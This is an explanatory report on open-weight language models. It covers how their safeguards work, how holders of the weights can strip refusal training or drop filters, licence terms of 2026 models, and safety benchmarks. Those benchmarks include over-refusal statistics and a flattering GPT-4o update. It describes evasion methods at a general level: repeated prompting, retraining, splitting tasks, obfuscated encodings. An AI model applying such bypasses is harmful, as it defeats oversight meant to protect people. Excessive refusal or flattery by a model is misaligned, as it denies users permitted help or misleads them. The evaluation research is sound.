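# Open-weight language models and the safety trade-offs of releasing them for commercial use

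## What is an open-weight model, and where do its safety measures sit?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and many models from the French company Mistral. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or a licensed host controls. Users reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Businesses often prefer open weights because they can run the model and keep their data on their own machines, and adapt the model to their work. The same access lets malicious users run the model out of the developer's sight and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

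### What the weights are

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. After trillions of words, the weights encode everything the model can do, but not in a form that anyone can read like a rulebook.

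In practice, a model's weights are a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that the company released in August 2025. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 gibibytes and fits on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

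Developers build such a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, which produces a base model. A base model continues the text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions in the same style. Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions, holds a conversation and usually refuses some requests. Many developers publish both versions, so a downloader can often start from a model that has had little or no training in refusal.

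Fine-tuning is training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, lists legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages as typical uses. Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training, which for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on high-end Nvidia chips. Much of the commercial appeal of open weights comes from this difference, because a small firm can adapt a model it could never have afforded to train.

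### Open weights and open source

A model needs more than downloadable weights to be properly called "open source", though people often use the term for open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Version 1.0 requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

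Few prominent models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that came with the data information OSI asks for. Models released with their data and code tend to come from research groups. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the institute Ai2 and SmolLM from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Much of the data for Nvidia's Nemotron models is public, but not all. Licence terms vary separately, and some open-weight models carry conditions on commercial use that no open-source licence would contain.

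Access to closed models also varies. Some developers let customers send requests only through an app, others through an API, and a few let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights. This fine-tuning runs on machines that the developer can monitor.

Missing training data makes an open-weight model's safety harder to assess. Outsiders can test how the model behaves, but without the data or a full account of it, they cannot check what the developer removed before training.

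### How safety gets into a model

Safety work begins before training, when developers filter some harmful material out of the text so that the model never learns it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, aimed especially at hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Developers filter at this stage because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and removing knowledge afterwards is hard, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

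Filtering has had uneven results so far. In the research that Casper and colleagues review, filters that cut out a whole scientific field sharply reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. Filters aimed at a behavior, such as toxicity, or at a niche topic did not provide lasting protection, and one study found a version of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Strict filters also discard many harmless documents. Computer security is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and nobody has shown that a filter can remove what helps attackers while keeping what defenders need.

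The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developer assembles sample requests with good answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests, and trains the base model to imitate them. In the standard method, the training algorithm lowers the sum of −log *p* over the words of each sample answer, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. This makes a refusal that appears often in the samples a likely response to similar requests. The tendency to refuse is spread across the same weights that store the model's grammar and knowledge of chemistry, rather than kept in a separate list of forbidden topics. Fine-tuning leaves most of the chemistry knowledge intact.

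Nobody can write a sample answer for every case, so developers also train on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they rate highly. This teaches finer distinctions than copying sample answers does, but it also passes on the raters' mistakes. Bengio and colleagues note that models trained this way sometimes flatter the user. They also give the example of a question about the weaknesses of national biothreat response plans, which could come from a health official or an attacker. A rater can't tell which from the words alone.

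Developers add variations on these methods. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Most leading developers also use adversarial training, in which they collect jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse) and train the model to resist them. People still find new jailbreaks. According to Bengio and colleagues, volunteers in one project produced over 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

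All of these measures change the weights. The remaining ones operate around the model while it is running. A content filter checks requests and answers, and blocks those that look harmful. The filter is often a small AI model, known as a guard model. Monitoring software looks for patterns of misuse across many requests, and staff can close the accounts responsible. The product people use therefore includes more than the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

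Safeguards sit either in the model itself or in the system that runs it. Data filtering, refusal examples and preference training are model-level safeguards, and their effects are included in the model file. Whoever runs the model has to apply system-level safeguards, which are content filters, usage monitoring and account bans.

### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a closed service for working code to break into a hospital's network. The request comes from an account, which may be linked to a payment card. An input filter may block the request. If it gets through, the model may refuse. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Later, monitoring may connect the request with others from the same account, and the company can ban the user. The company can also tighten the filter or retrain the model, which improves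 the service's safety measures for every user.

Attackers still get past these layers of safeguards on leading models at a high rate, and a patient attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. But each attempt carries some risk of exposure, and the company can learn from the attempts it catches.

Now suppose the same person sends the same request to a downloaded model on a private computer. The only remaining safeguards are those built into the weights through training. The model will decline if its refusal training holds, and its answer may be poor if the developer filtered the right material out of the training data. Nobody is monitoring repeated attempts, and there is no account to close. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of open models in 2026. It reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier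 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that a small number of repeat attempts got round the refusals. Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, often with little effort.

A developer can publish a filter with the weights but cannot make anyone use it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that the filter is an extra step in the code that runs the model, so anyone with the weights and some technical skill can write new code that omits it.

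Most companies that build on open weights are in neither position. A retailer that runs a customer chatbot on gpt-oss takes on the role that OpenAI plays for ChatGPT. If a customer sends the request about the hospital, the safeguards are the model's own refusal training and the retailer's filters, logs and account rules, if any. OpenAI warned that some businesses would need extra safeguards to replicate the "system-level protections" of its own services. If a firm rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host may run some of the checks.

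### What a developer gives up on release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses several powers. It can no longer see how people use their copies, so it cannot detect or study misuse. It also cannot verify who its users are, ban them, or withdraw the model. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and the flawed version keeps working.

Two OpenAI releases show the difference. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluators then found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote. If a comparable fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have done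 little more than post a warning and a new file.

Deleting the official copy of a model from a hosting site such as Hugging Face makes the model harder to find and deters many casual users, but a determined person can look for a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. Closing a hosted service does even less. In late 2025 Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented a defamatory accusation. Android Authority reported that Gemma remained available to developers through an API. In a statement from her office, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), the senator objected that developers had already exported the weights and built them into hundreds of applications. She was an aggrieved party and the figure of hundreds is her own, but she was right on the technical point, because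 a change to AI Studio could not affect those copies.

The same permanence also appeals to businesses. A provider can alter or retire a closed model that a company has built on, but, as AISI points out, no provider can change or deprecate weights the company has downloaded.

### From LLaMA to the Chinese-led releases of 2026

The modern run of open-weight models began in February 2023 with Meta's LLaMA, followed by Llama 2 in July. The French company Mistral released Mistral 7B that September and Mixtral in December, and for a time European models led in downloads. Meta took the lead with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Chinese developers then moved ahead with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in September 2024, DeepSeek V3 in December and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, date the crossover in total downloads to late July 2025,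 days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. By March 2026 they counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. Automated systems inflate such counts, but usage data also suggest a Chinese lead. According to Mozilla, seven of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, were Chinese models with open weights. Major releases in 2026 included Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July. Among Western companies, Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1. Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that Ergo matched a level a closed model had reached 175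 days earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model as of December 3, 2026, was 64 days behind when it was released on November 4.

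## Which open-weight models may a business use, and on what terms?

The right to sell products built on an open-weight model comes from the licence its developer publishes with the weights, not from being able to download them. Many open-weight models of 2026, especially the smaller ones, have standard software licences that let any business use them for almost any purpose. Several of the most capable have licences that their developers wrote themselves, with the strictest conditions for companies that charge others for access to the model.

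Models in the same family can have different licences. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a comparison of eight developers' terms, recommends checking the exact model a company plans to deploy. The table below therefore lists individual models, with their terms as of September 2026. B stands for billions of parameters and T for trillions. "Active" parameters are those used for each piece of text, since many large models use only part of their network at a time.

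| Model and release | Developer | Parameters | Licence | Main commercial condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | Alibaba | 27B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (2026) | Alibaba | 125B, 6B active | Qwen Community License 1.0 | Separate licence to host the model for others or sell a coding or office assistant |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (August 2026) | Alibaba | 2.4T, 95B active | Qwen3.8-Max License | $50 million revenue limit for hosts and sellers of coding assistants |
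| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek | 671B, 37B active | MIT | Keep the notice |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 753B | Custom, close to MIT | Security review for hosts with over $10 billion in yearly revenue |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 321B, 18B active | MIT | Keep the notice |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot AI | 2.8T, 104B active | Kimi K3 License | Agreement with Moonshot for hosts with over $20 million in yearly revenue |
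| MiniMax M3 (2026) | MiniMax | – | MiniMax Community License | Display of the model's name; written permission above $20 million in yearly product revenue |
| Gemma 4 (April 2026) | Google | Five sizes, 2B to 31B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
| Mistral 3 (December 2025) | Mistral | 3B to 675B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
| Codestral (May 2024) | Mistral | 22B | Mistral Non-Production License | No commercial supply without a separate licence |
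| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Meta | 109B and 400B, 17B active | Llama 4 Community License | No licence for EU companies; display of "Built with Llama" |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Meta | 30B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | OpenAI | 21B and 117B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (2026) | Nvidia | 30B, 3B active | OpenMDW 1.1 | Keep the licence and notices |
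| OLMo 3 (November 2025) | Ai2 | 7B and 32B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |

A new version can have different terms, so the license needs a separate check for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are newer than their developers' models in the table. License summaries on other companies' sites can be wrong. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a page where developers can try the model, lists a "Modified MIT License", but Moonshot AI's own model card, *Kimi K3*, names the stricter Kimi K3 License. Renting a model from a cloud company doesn't remove the developer's conditions, and it may add the cloud company's own.

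### What MIT and Apache 2.0 allow

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, publish, distribute and sell the material without paying the developer a fee, provided that every copy or substantial portion includes the copyright and permission notices. A company may therefore build an MIT-licensed model into a paid product or charge others for access to it. It may also fine-tune the model on its own data and keep the result private.

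Apache 2.0 gives much the same freedom in more careful legal language. Its copyright grant is irrevocable, and it includes a patent licence that stops anyone who contributed to the model from suing users over patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. A user who starts a patent lawsuit over the material loses the patent licence.

Neither licence limits a user's revenue or number of customers, and neither bans training a competing model. Both provide the model "as is", so a business has no warranty under the licence if the model gives a customer harmful advice. The licences also don't settle whether the developer had the right to train on all the data it used.

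If a developer tightens the terms for its next model, a business can keep using the old one. Zhipu, for example, wrote a custom licence for GLM-5.3, but companies can still use GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence.

### Limits by revenue, users and line of business

Custom licences usually permit commercial use up to some limit. A company needs Meta's permission to use Llama 4 if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. Only a handful of companies are that large, and a start-up that grows past the limit later doesn't need to ask. Alibaba set a limit of 100 million monthly users for Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, and that limit applies whenever a product crosses it.

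Moonshot's limit for Kimi K3 affects many more companies. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the clause in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It covers any company with a "Model as a Service" business, roughly one that rents out access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The figure includes all of the group's revenue, not just revenue from K3. According to IntuitionLabs, the condition doesn't apply to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or hosts it has certified.

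The technology blog Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. The threshold may affect small companies too. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than most businesses can run, so most will rent the model from a host. In early-stage talks in August 2026, Moonshot sought as much as 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3 on their clouds, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, which cites Reuters. A host that pays such a share will probably pass some of the cost on to its customers.

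MiniMax's licence for M3 applies a $20 million yearly limit to revenue from the products and services that use the model, rather than to a company's total revenue. A large company with a small M3 product only has to send MiniMax a one-time notice by email, and it needs written permission once that product's revenue exceeds the limit. MiniMax released its earlier M1 model under the unmodified Apache 2.0 licence, then banned all commercial use of M2.7 without written permission.

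Alibaba restricts particular lines of business. The Qwen Community License, reproduced on Qwen's Hugging Face page for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, requires a separate licence from any company, whatever its revenue, that hosts the model for others or sells an "AI Work Assistant", a product mainly for coding or office work. A translation tool or a shopping assistant doesn't count. The licence gives two of Alibaba's own products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples of work assistants, so the clause looks like an attempt to stop rivals from using Alibaba's model to compete with it.

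The same licence exempts internal use, but only if neither the software nor its outputs become available to third parties. Read literally, the exemption is narrow, because employees routinely put a model's output into emails, documents and published code.

Two other Qwen3.8 models carry different terms. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports a $50 million revenue limit for hosts and coding-assistant companies that use the 2.4-trillion-parameter model. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, which sets no revenue limit. This smaller model will also be the only one of the three that many businesses can run on their own hardware.

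### Duties to show the model's name

Some licences require a company to tell its customers which model it uses. Anyone who distributes a product with Llama 4 must display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. A company that trains a new model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must begin the new model's name with "Llama". MiniMax requires every commercial user, however small, to display "Built with MiniMax M3".

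Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph. That paragraph required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display "Kimi K2" prominently on its interface. K3's licence keeps a similar requirement and adds a condition for hosts.

Having to display a notice naming the model can put a company off, even though the notice costs nothing to print. A software firm that sells an assistant to banks under its own brand may not want to advertise that a competitor could download the same model, or that the model comes from China.

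### The two licences of GLM-5.3

Zhipu, which releases its models under the name Z.ai, published two models with similar names but different licences. Some accounts describe GLM-5.3 as MIT-licensed, while others describe a licence that requires a security review of very large companies.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under the plain MIT licence, according to Z.ai's post *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*. The full GLM-5.3 has its own licence. Its official Hugging Face record, *GLM-5.3*, carries the tag "license:other", which marks a licence outside the site's standard list. An article by the Italian technology company noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, finds that this licence follows the MIT text almost word for word, with one added condition.

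That condition applies to companies that run a Model as a Service business and, together with their affiliates, have revenue of more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Such a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before it uses the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, but must be reasonable. The licence defines Model as a Service as giving third parties access to the model with meaningful control over inputs, settings or training data. The definition excludes finished products in which the model powers specific features, and services that only pass requests on to a model hosted elsewhere.

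Few companies other than the biggest cloud providers meet both tests. For everyone else, as noze points out, the licence works much like MIT, although it falls outside the usual definition of open source because it includes a condition that depends on one company's approval. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, observe that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", while the Chinese version uses a term defined in Chinese law. A small hosting company that belongs to a large industrial group could therefore be unsure whether the group's revenue counts.

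According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 is strong at computer security tasks, so Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks as a safety precaution while selected security partners evaluated them.

### How Google, Meta and Mistral changed their terms

Google used to restrict how people could use Gemma. It released the first three generations under its own terms of use, which included a prohibited-use policy. Anyone who distributed Gemma or a fine-tuned version of it had to hold recipients to the same restrictions. This applied to companies that shipped the weights to customers as part of a product.

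In April 2026 Google switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4. In its announcement, *Gemma 4*, Google credits feedback from developers and promises them complete control over their data, infrastructure and models. It describes the new licence as a way to avoid "restrictive barriers" and does not mention the old policy. Google first released Gemma 4 in four sizes, and Google DeepMind's model card, *gemma-4-31B*, now lists a fifth, with 12 billion parameters. A company that still runs Gemma 3 should check the terms that came with its copy.

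The change removed paperwork for ordinary businesses. Google also lost a contractual ground for objecting to legal uses that the old policy prohibited. Fraud committed with Gemma is still a crime, and the refusal training in the weights doesn't depend on the licence.

Meta made a similar move four months later, on August 10, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model for personal computers, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, 2026). *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) calls this a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, also welcomed the absence of commercial restrictions, but pointed out that Meta had released only the weights, without the training data or code. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), which reports her comments, describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese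 rivals. Meta also promised to publish the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026).

The leading Chinese developers, by contrast, have moved away from permissive licences. After DeepSeek adopted MIT for R1 in January 2025, many of them chose MIT or Apache 2.0, but by September 2026 Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba had all put custom licences on their largest models. The most likely explanation is commercial. Google and Meta have other sources of income and want developers to adopt their models, whereas the makers of the most popular open-weight models want a share of what hosting companies earn from running them.

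Mistral releases some models under a permissive licence and restricts others. It released the whole Mistral 3 family, from the small Ministral models to Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. Some other models fall under the Mistral Non-Production License, which Mistral introduced in May 2024 with the coding model Codestral. That licence forbids companies of any size from supplying the model or a modified version in the course of a commercial activity, unless Mistral grants a separate licence. IntuitionLabs notes that the licence treats the model's outputs separately, so the ban doesn't automatically cover text or code the model writes. A third licence, the Mistral Research License, is stricter and rules out use by a company's employees in the course of business.

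### A worked example

Suppose a software company in Lyon has $30 million in yearly revenue. It wants to sell hotels subscriptions to an assistant that answers guests' questions, and expects to earn $8 million a year from it. The company is considering Gemma 4, GLM-5.3, MiniMax M3, Kimi K3 and Llama 4, and will run the model it chooses on rented servers.

A company that runs an assistant for hotels on its own servers can use Gemma 4 without asking permission. Most of the conditions in Gemma 4's licence, Apache 2.0, apply when a company passes on copies of the model. If the company later installs the assistant on hotels' own computers, it has to include the licence and notices.

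GLM-5.3 is also available. The company's revenue is far below the $10 billion that would trigger a security review, so it doesn't matter whether its assistant counts as Model as a Service.

The company can use MiniMax M3 without MiniMax's written permission unless revenue from the assistant itself, now $8 million, passes $20 million. It has to email MiniMax a notice, display "Built with MiniMax M3", observe the licence's list of prohibited uses and not allow its customers to breach that list.

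Kimi K3 is harder to judge. The company already exceeds Moonshot's $20 million limit, which applies to its total revenue, so the answer depends on whether a hotel assistant is a Model as a Service business. A finished product with a narrow purpose probably isn't one, and Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 expressly excludes such products. But the company would be relying on its own reading of Moonshot's licence, and should ask Moonshot to confirm it in writing. It could also avoid the question by renting K3 from a host that Moonshot has certified. If the company let hotels' programmers send their own requests directly to K3, it would almost certainly need an agreement with Moonshot.

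A company in Lyon can't build a product on Llama 4. Its models handle images as well as text, and Meta doesn't license such models to companies whose principal place of business is in the European Union. An exception for end users does let an EU hotel use an assistant that a Texan company built on Llama 4. The exclusion wouldn't apply to a competitor in London, but that competitor couldn't rely on the licence for Tencent's Hunyuan models, which excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

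The result would be different if the company made an assistant for office work. It would then need a licence from Alibaba to use Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, even before it had earned anything, but it could use Qwen3.8-27B without permission.

### Do use restrictions protect anyone?

Some licences also forbid particular uses. MiniMax bans five uses of M3: unlawful content, any military purpose, harm to minors, false information meant to cause harm, and the promotion of discrimination or hate speech. Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to Llama 4. Tencent's policy for Hunyuan forbids automated decisions that affect people's rights or safety in areas such as medicine, credit, hiring and policing. Tencent also bans using the model's outputs to improve other AI models, which protects Tencent's business more than the public.

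These clauses are weak against someone who intends harm. Fraud and the abuse of children are already crimes, and a person willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. The developer also has little chance of discovering a breach, because it can't see what people do with copies on their own machines.

Even if the developer found out about a violation, it might not be able to enforce its license. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, because an algorithm sets the numbers rather than a person. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract law, and someone who downloaded a reposted copy may never have agreed to the contract. Courts have rarely ruled on these questions.

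Two public disputes in March 2026 were about whether companies had credited the models they built on. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes how the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot responded to the reports by congratulating Cursor and stating that the company had access through an authorized commercial partnership (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Days after Cursor's launch, the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting DeepSeek's MIT licence file. Outsiders could discover both cases because the products were public, whereas a criminal who uses a downloaded model to write fraudulent emails leaves no comparable evidence of a licence breach.

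Use restrictions have more effect on companies with customers, lawyers and a reputation to protect. The M3 licence forbids a business to "allow others to use" the model for the listed purposes. A careful business will copy the bans into its own customer contracts, and may add filters or close accounts to enforce them, so a licence can lead to system-level safeguards that the developer couldn't impose directly. But the restrictions can also block harmless work. The ban on "any military purpose" could exclude a system that schedules an army's medical appointments, and a cautious lawyer may advise against using the model at all.

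Z.ai's security review is easier to enforce than a ban on misuse, because it covers few companies and they advertise the models they host. If Z.ai conducts the review well, it could improve the filters and monitoring on services that many people use. But it covers only the largest hosts, which probably already have the most security staff. A smaller host can offer GLM-5.3 without review, and an attacker can download the weights and run the model without a host.

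## How do Gemma, Mistral and other small open models compare on safety?

In most published tests, Google's small Gemma models and Meta's small Llama models refuse the great majority of harmful requests. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, answers far more of them but also refuses fewer harmless requests. The size of the gap depends heavily on the questions and the grading. Mistral 7B gives almost no harmful answers in some tests but answers 91% of the harmful requests in another. Most of this evidence covers models released between 2023 and 2025, with much less on Gemma 4 or Mistral's latest small models.

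### How researchers measure refusal

A safety test starts with a list of harmful requests. Many researchers use published lists, such as SORRY-Bench, which has 450 clearly harmful prompts in 45 categories according to *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026). The researcher sends each request to the model, and a grader decides whether the answer gives usable help. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model gives usable help.

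A large test produces more answers than people can read, so another language model usually grades them, and people check a sample of its decisions. Graders often disagree about what counts as harmful. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected more than 7.1 million answers from 21 open-weight models and had two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, grade all of them. The two graders agreed almost perfectly on how often each model refused harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.990, but on harmful answers the correlation was only 0.356. On one test set, Meta's grader put the harmful compliance rate of Llama 3.1 8B at 0.11%, and Alibaba's put it at 1.12%. The graders differed mostly over answers that gave indirect help or mixed help with warnings.

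The threshold for "harmful" matters as much as the choice of grader. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested seven open models as agents, which can call software tools as well as write text. Raising the threshold by one point on the grading scale cut their average harm rate from 74.5% to 59.5%. It's therefore risky to compare harm rates from different studies. Comparisons between models within a single study are more reliable because every model faces the same questions and grader.

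A low harmful compliance rate doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that refuses every request scores a perfect 0%. Researchers therefore measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. The XSTest test set mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. One harmless request is about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2 refused on the grounds that it could not help harm any living being, "including a Python process". OR-Bench, another test set, contains harmless requests whose subject makes them look suspicious.

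Al Hasan and Biswas found no relationship across their 21 models between how often a model refused harmless requests and how well it refused harmful ones (the correlation was −0.03). Airavata 7B, a model built for Indian users, refused 41% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones.

Over-refusal tests use trick questions, so they exaggerate how often models refuse ordinary users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, of 100,000 prompts real users had typed into a chatbot, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 4.3% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra refused 2.7%. Some of those prompts may have deserved a refusal, so the true over-refusal rates are probably lower.

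### A direct comparison of five small models

The most detailed recent comparison is Maddula's *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (October 2026). Maddula, an independent researcher, tested two Gemma models, two Llama models and Mistral 7B on 300 harmful requests. A language model wrote the requests, 50 for each of six subjects: cybercrime, chemical and biological materials, disinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and physical harm.

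Real users don't always write in plain English, so Maddula also converted each request into six other forms: emoji, look-alike letters from another alphabet, digits in place of letters, encoded text, invisible characters, and a mixture. Including the plain versions, each model received 2,100 prompts, for 10,500 answers in total.

Most studies label answers as either harmful or safe. Maddula added two labels, one for answers in which the model had misunderstood the request and one for answers too garbled or incomplete to judge. A simple rule labelled short refusals as safe, and Nemotron 3 Ultra graded the rest. A person then checked 100 random answers without seeing the labels and agreed with 93 of the labels, including all 14 that marked an answer as harmful.

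| Model | Harmful answers, plain text | Harmful answers, all seven forms | Safe answers, all forms | Misunderstood, all forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 50.1% | 8.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 3.8% | 93.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 2.9% | 79.4% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 1.4% | 70.3% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.5% | 85.2% | 14.2% |

The plain-text results are the easiest to interpret, because the models understood almost every request. Out of 300 requests each, Mistral 7B complied with 273 (91%), Gemma 2 9B with 36, Gemma 3 4B with 22, Llama 3.2 3B with 10 and Llama 3.1 8B with 2. Mistral 7B produced 80% of all the harmful plain-text answers. Including it raises the average compliance rate from 5.8% for the other four models to 22.9% for all five.

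The two Gemma models differ by only 14 answers, too few to say with confidence that the newer one is safer. The difference between Mistral 7B and either Gemma model is far too large to be due to chance.

Maddula also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which gave harmful answers to 3 of the 300 plain requests, but left it out of the main results because part of its run used different settings.

Emoji and invisible characters left the requests readable. With these versions, both Gemma models' rates of harmful compliance fell to between 0.3% and 1.3%, while Mistral 7B's stayed above 80%.

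### When confusion looks like safety

Mistral 7B gave no harmful answers when requests arrived as encoded text, mainly because it misunderstood 97% of them, not because it had become safer. It often claimed to have decoded the requests it misunderstood. It answered a request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce, and a request for ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Gemma 3 4B responded to a question about making chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party.

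A test with only two labels, harmful and not harmful, would count the tomato sauce answer as a success. Maddula used the same 300 requests in every form, which shows how large this error would be. The five models gave 343 harmful answers to the plain requests. When the same models received those requests in encoded form, 299 of the harmful answers became misunderstandings, only 34 became safe answers, and 10 were impossible to judge.

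This protection is unlikely to last, because a more capable model may decode the text correctly, and its safety then depends on whether it refuses. Leaving out the misunderstood and unclear answers gives a fairer comparison. On that basis, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 1,053 of 1,222 requests, or 86%, compared with 50.1% overall. The same calculation gives 3.9% for Gemma 2 9B, 3.5% for Gemma 3 4B, 1.9% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The order of the models doesn't change.

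A small model might also score well on safety because it knows too little to give useful help. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test based on US crimes, checked this for Gemma 2B, one of Google's smallest early models. Gemma 2B refused between 63% and 92% of requests, depending on the method of attack. When an attack succeeded, the model's instructions were about as specific as those of larger models, so its low harm scores came mainly from refusing.

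Maddula's study has several weaknesses. Each model answered each prompt only once, although a model can answer the same question differently each time. Maddula asked Mistral 7B and both Gemma models to keep their answers under 75 words but gave the Llama models no limit, and many answers from Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B broke off before the end. All five models ran in compressed versions, which may have made them worse at reading unusual text. The grader also seems to have used the "misunderstood" label too freely. In a separate check of 25 answers to the hardest written forms, the human reader agreed with only 15 of the grader's labels.

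None of these problems is likely to explain the gap between Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, because both had the same word limit and type of compression. A more serious problem is that Maddula included no harmless requests, so the study can't show whether the Llama and Gemma models detected harm or were simply quicker to refuse anything that sounded alarming.

### What refusal costs ordinary users

Al Hasan and Biswas tested several of the same models on both harmless and harmful requests. The table gives some of their results, as graded by Meta's model.

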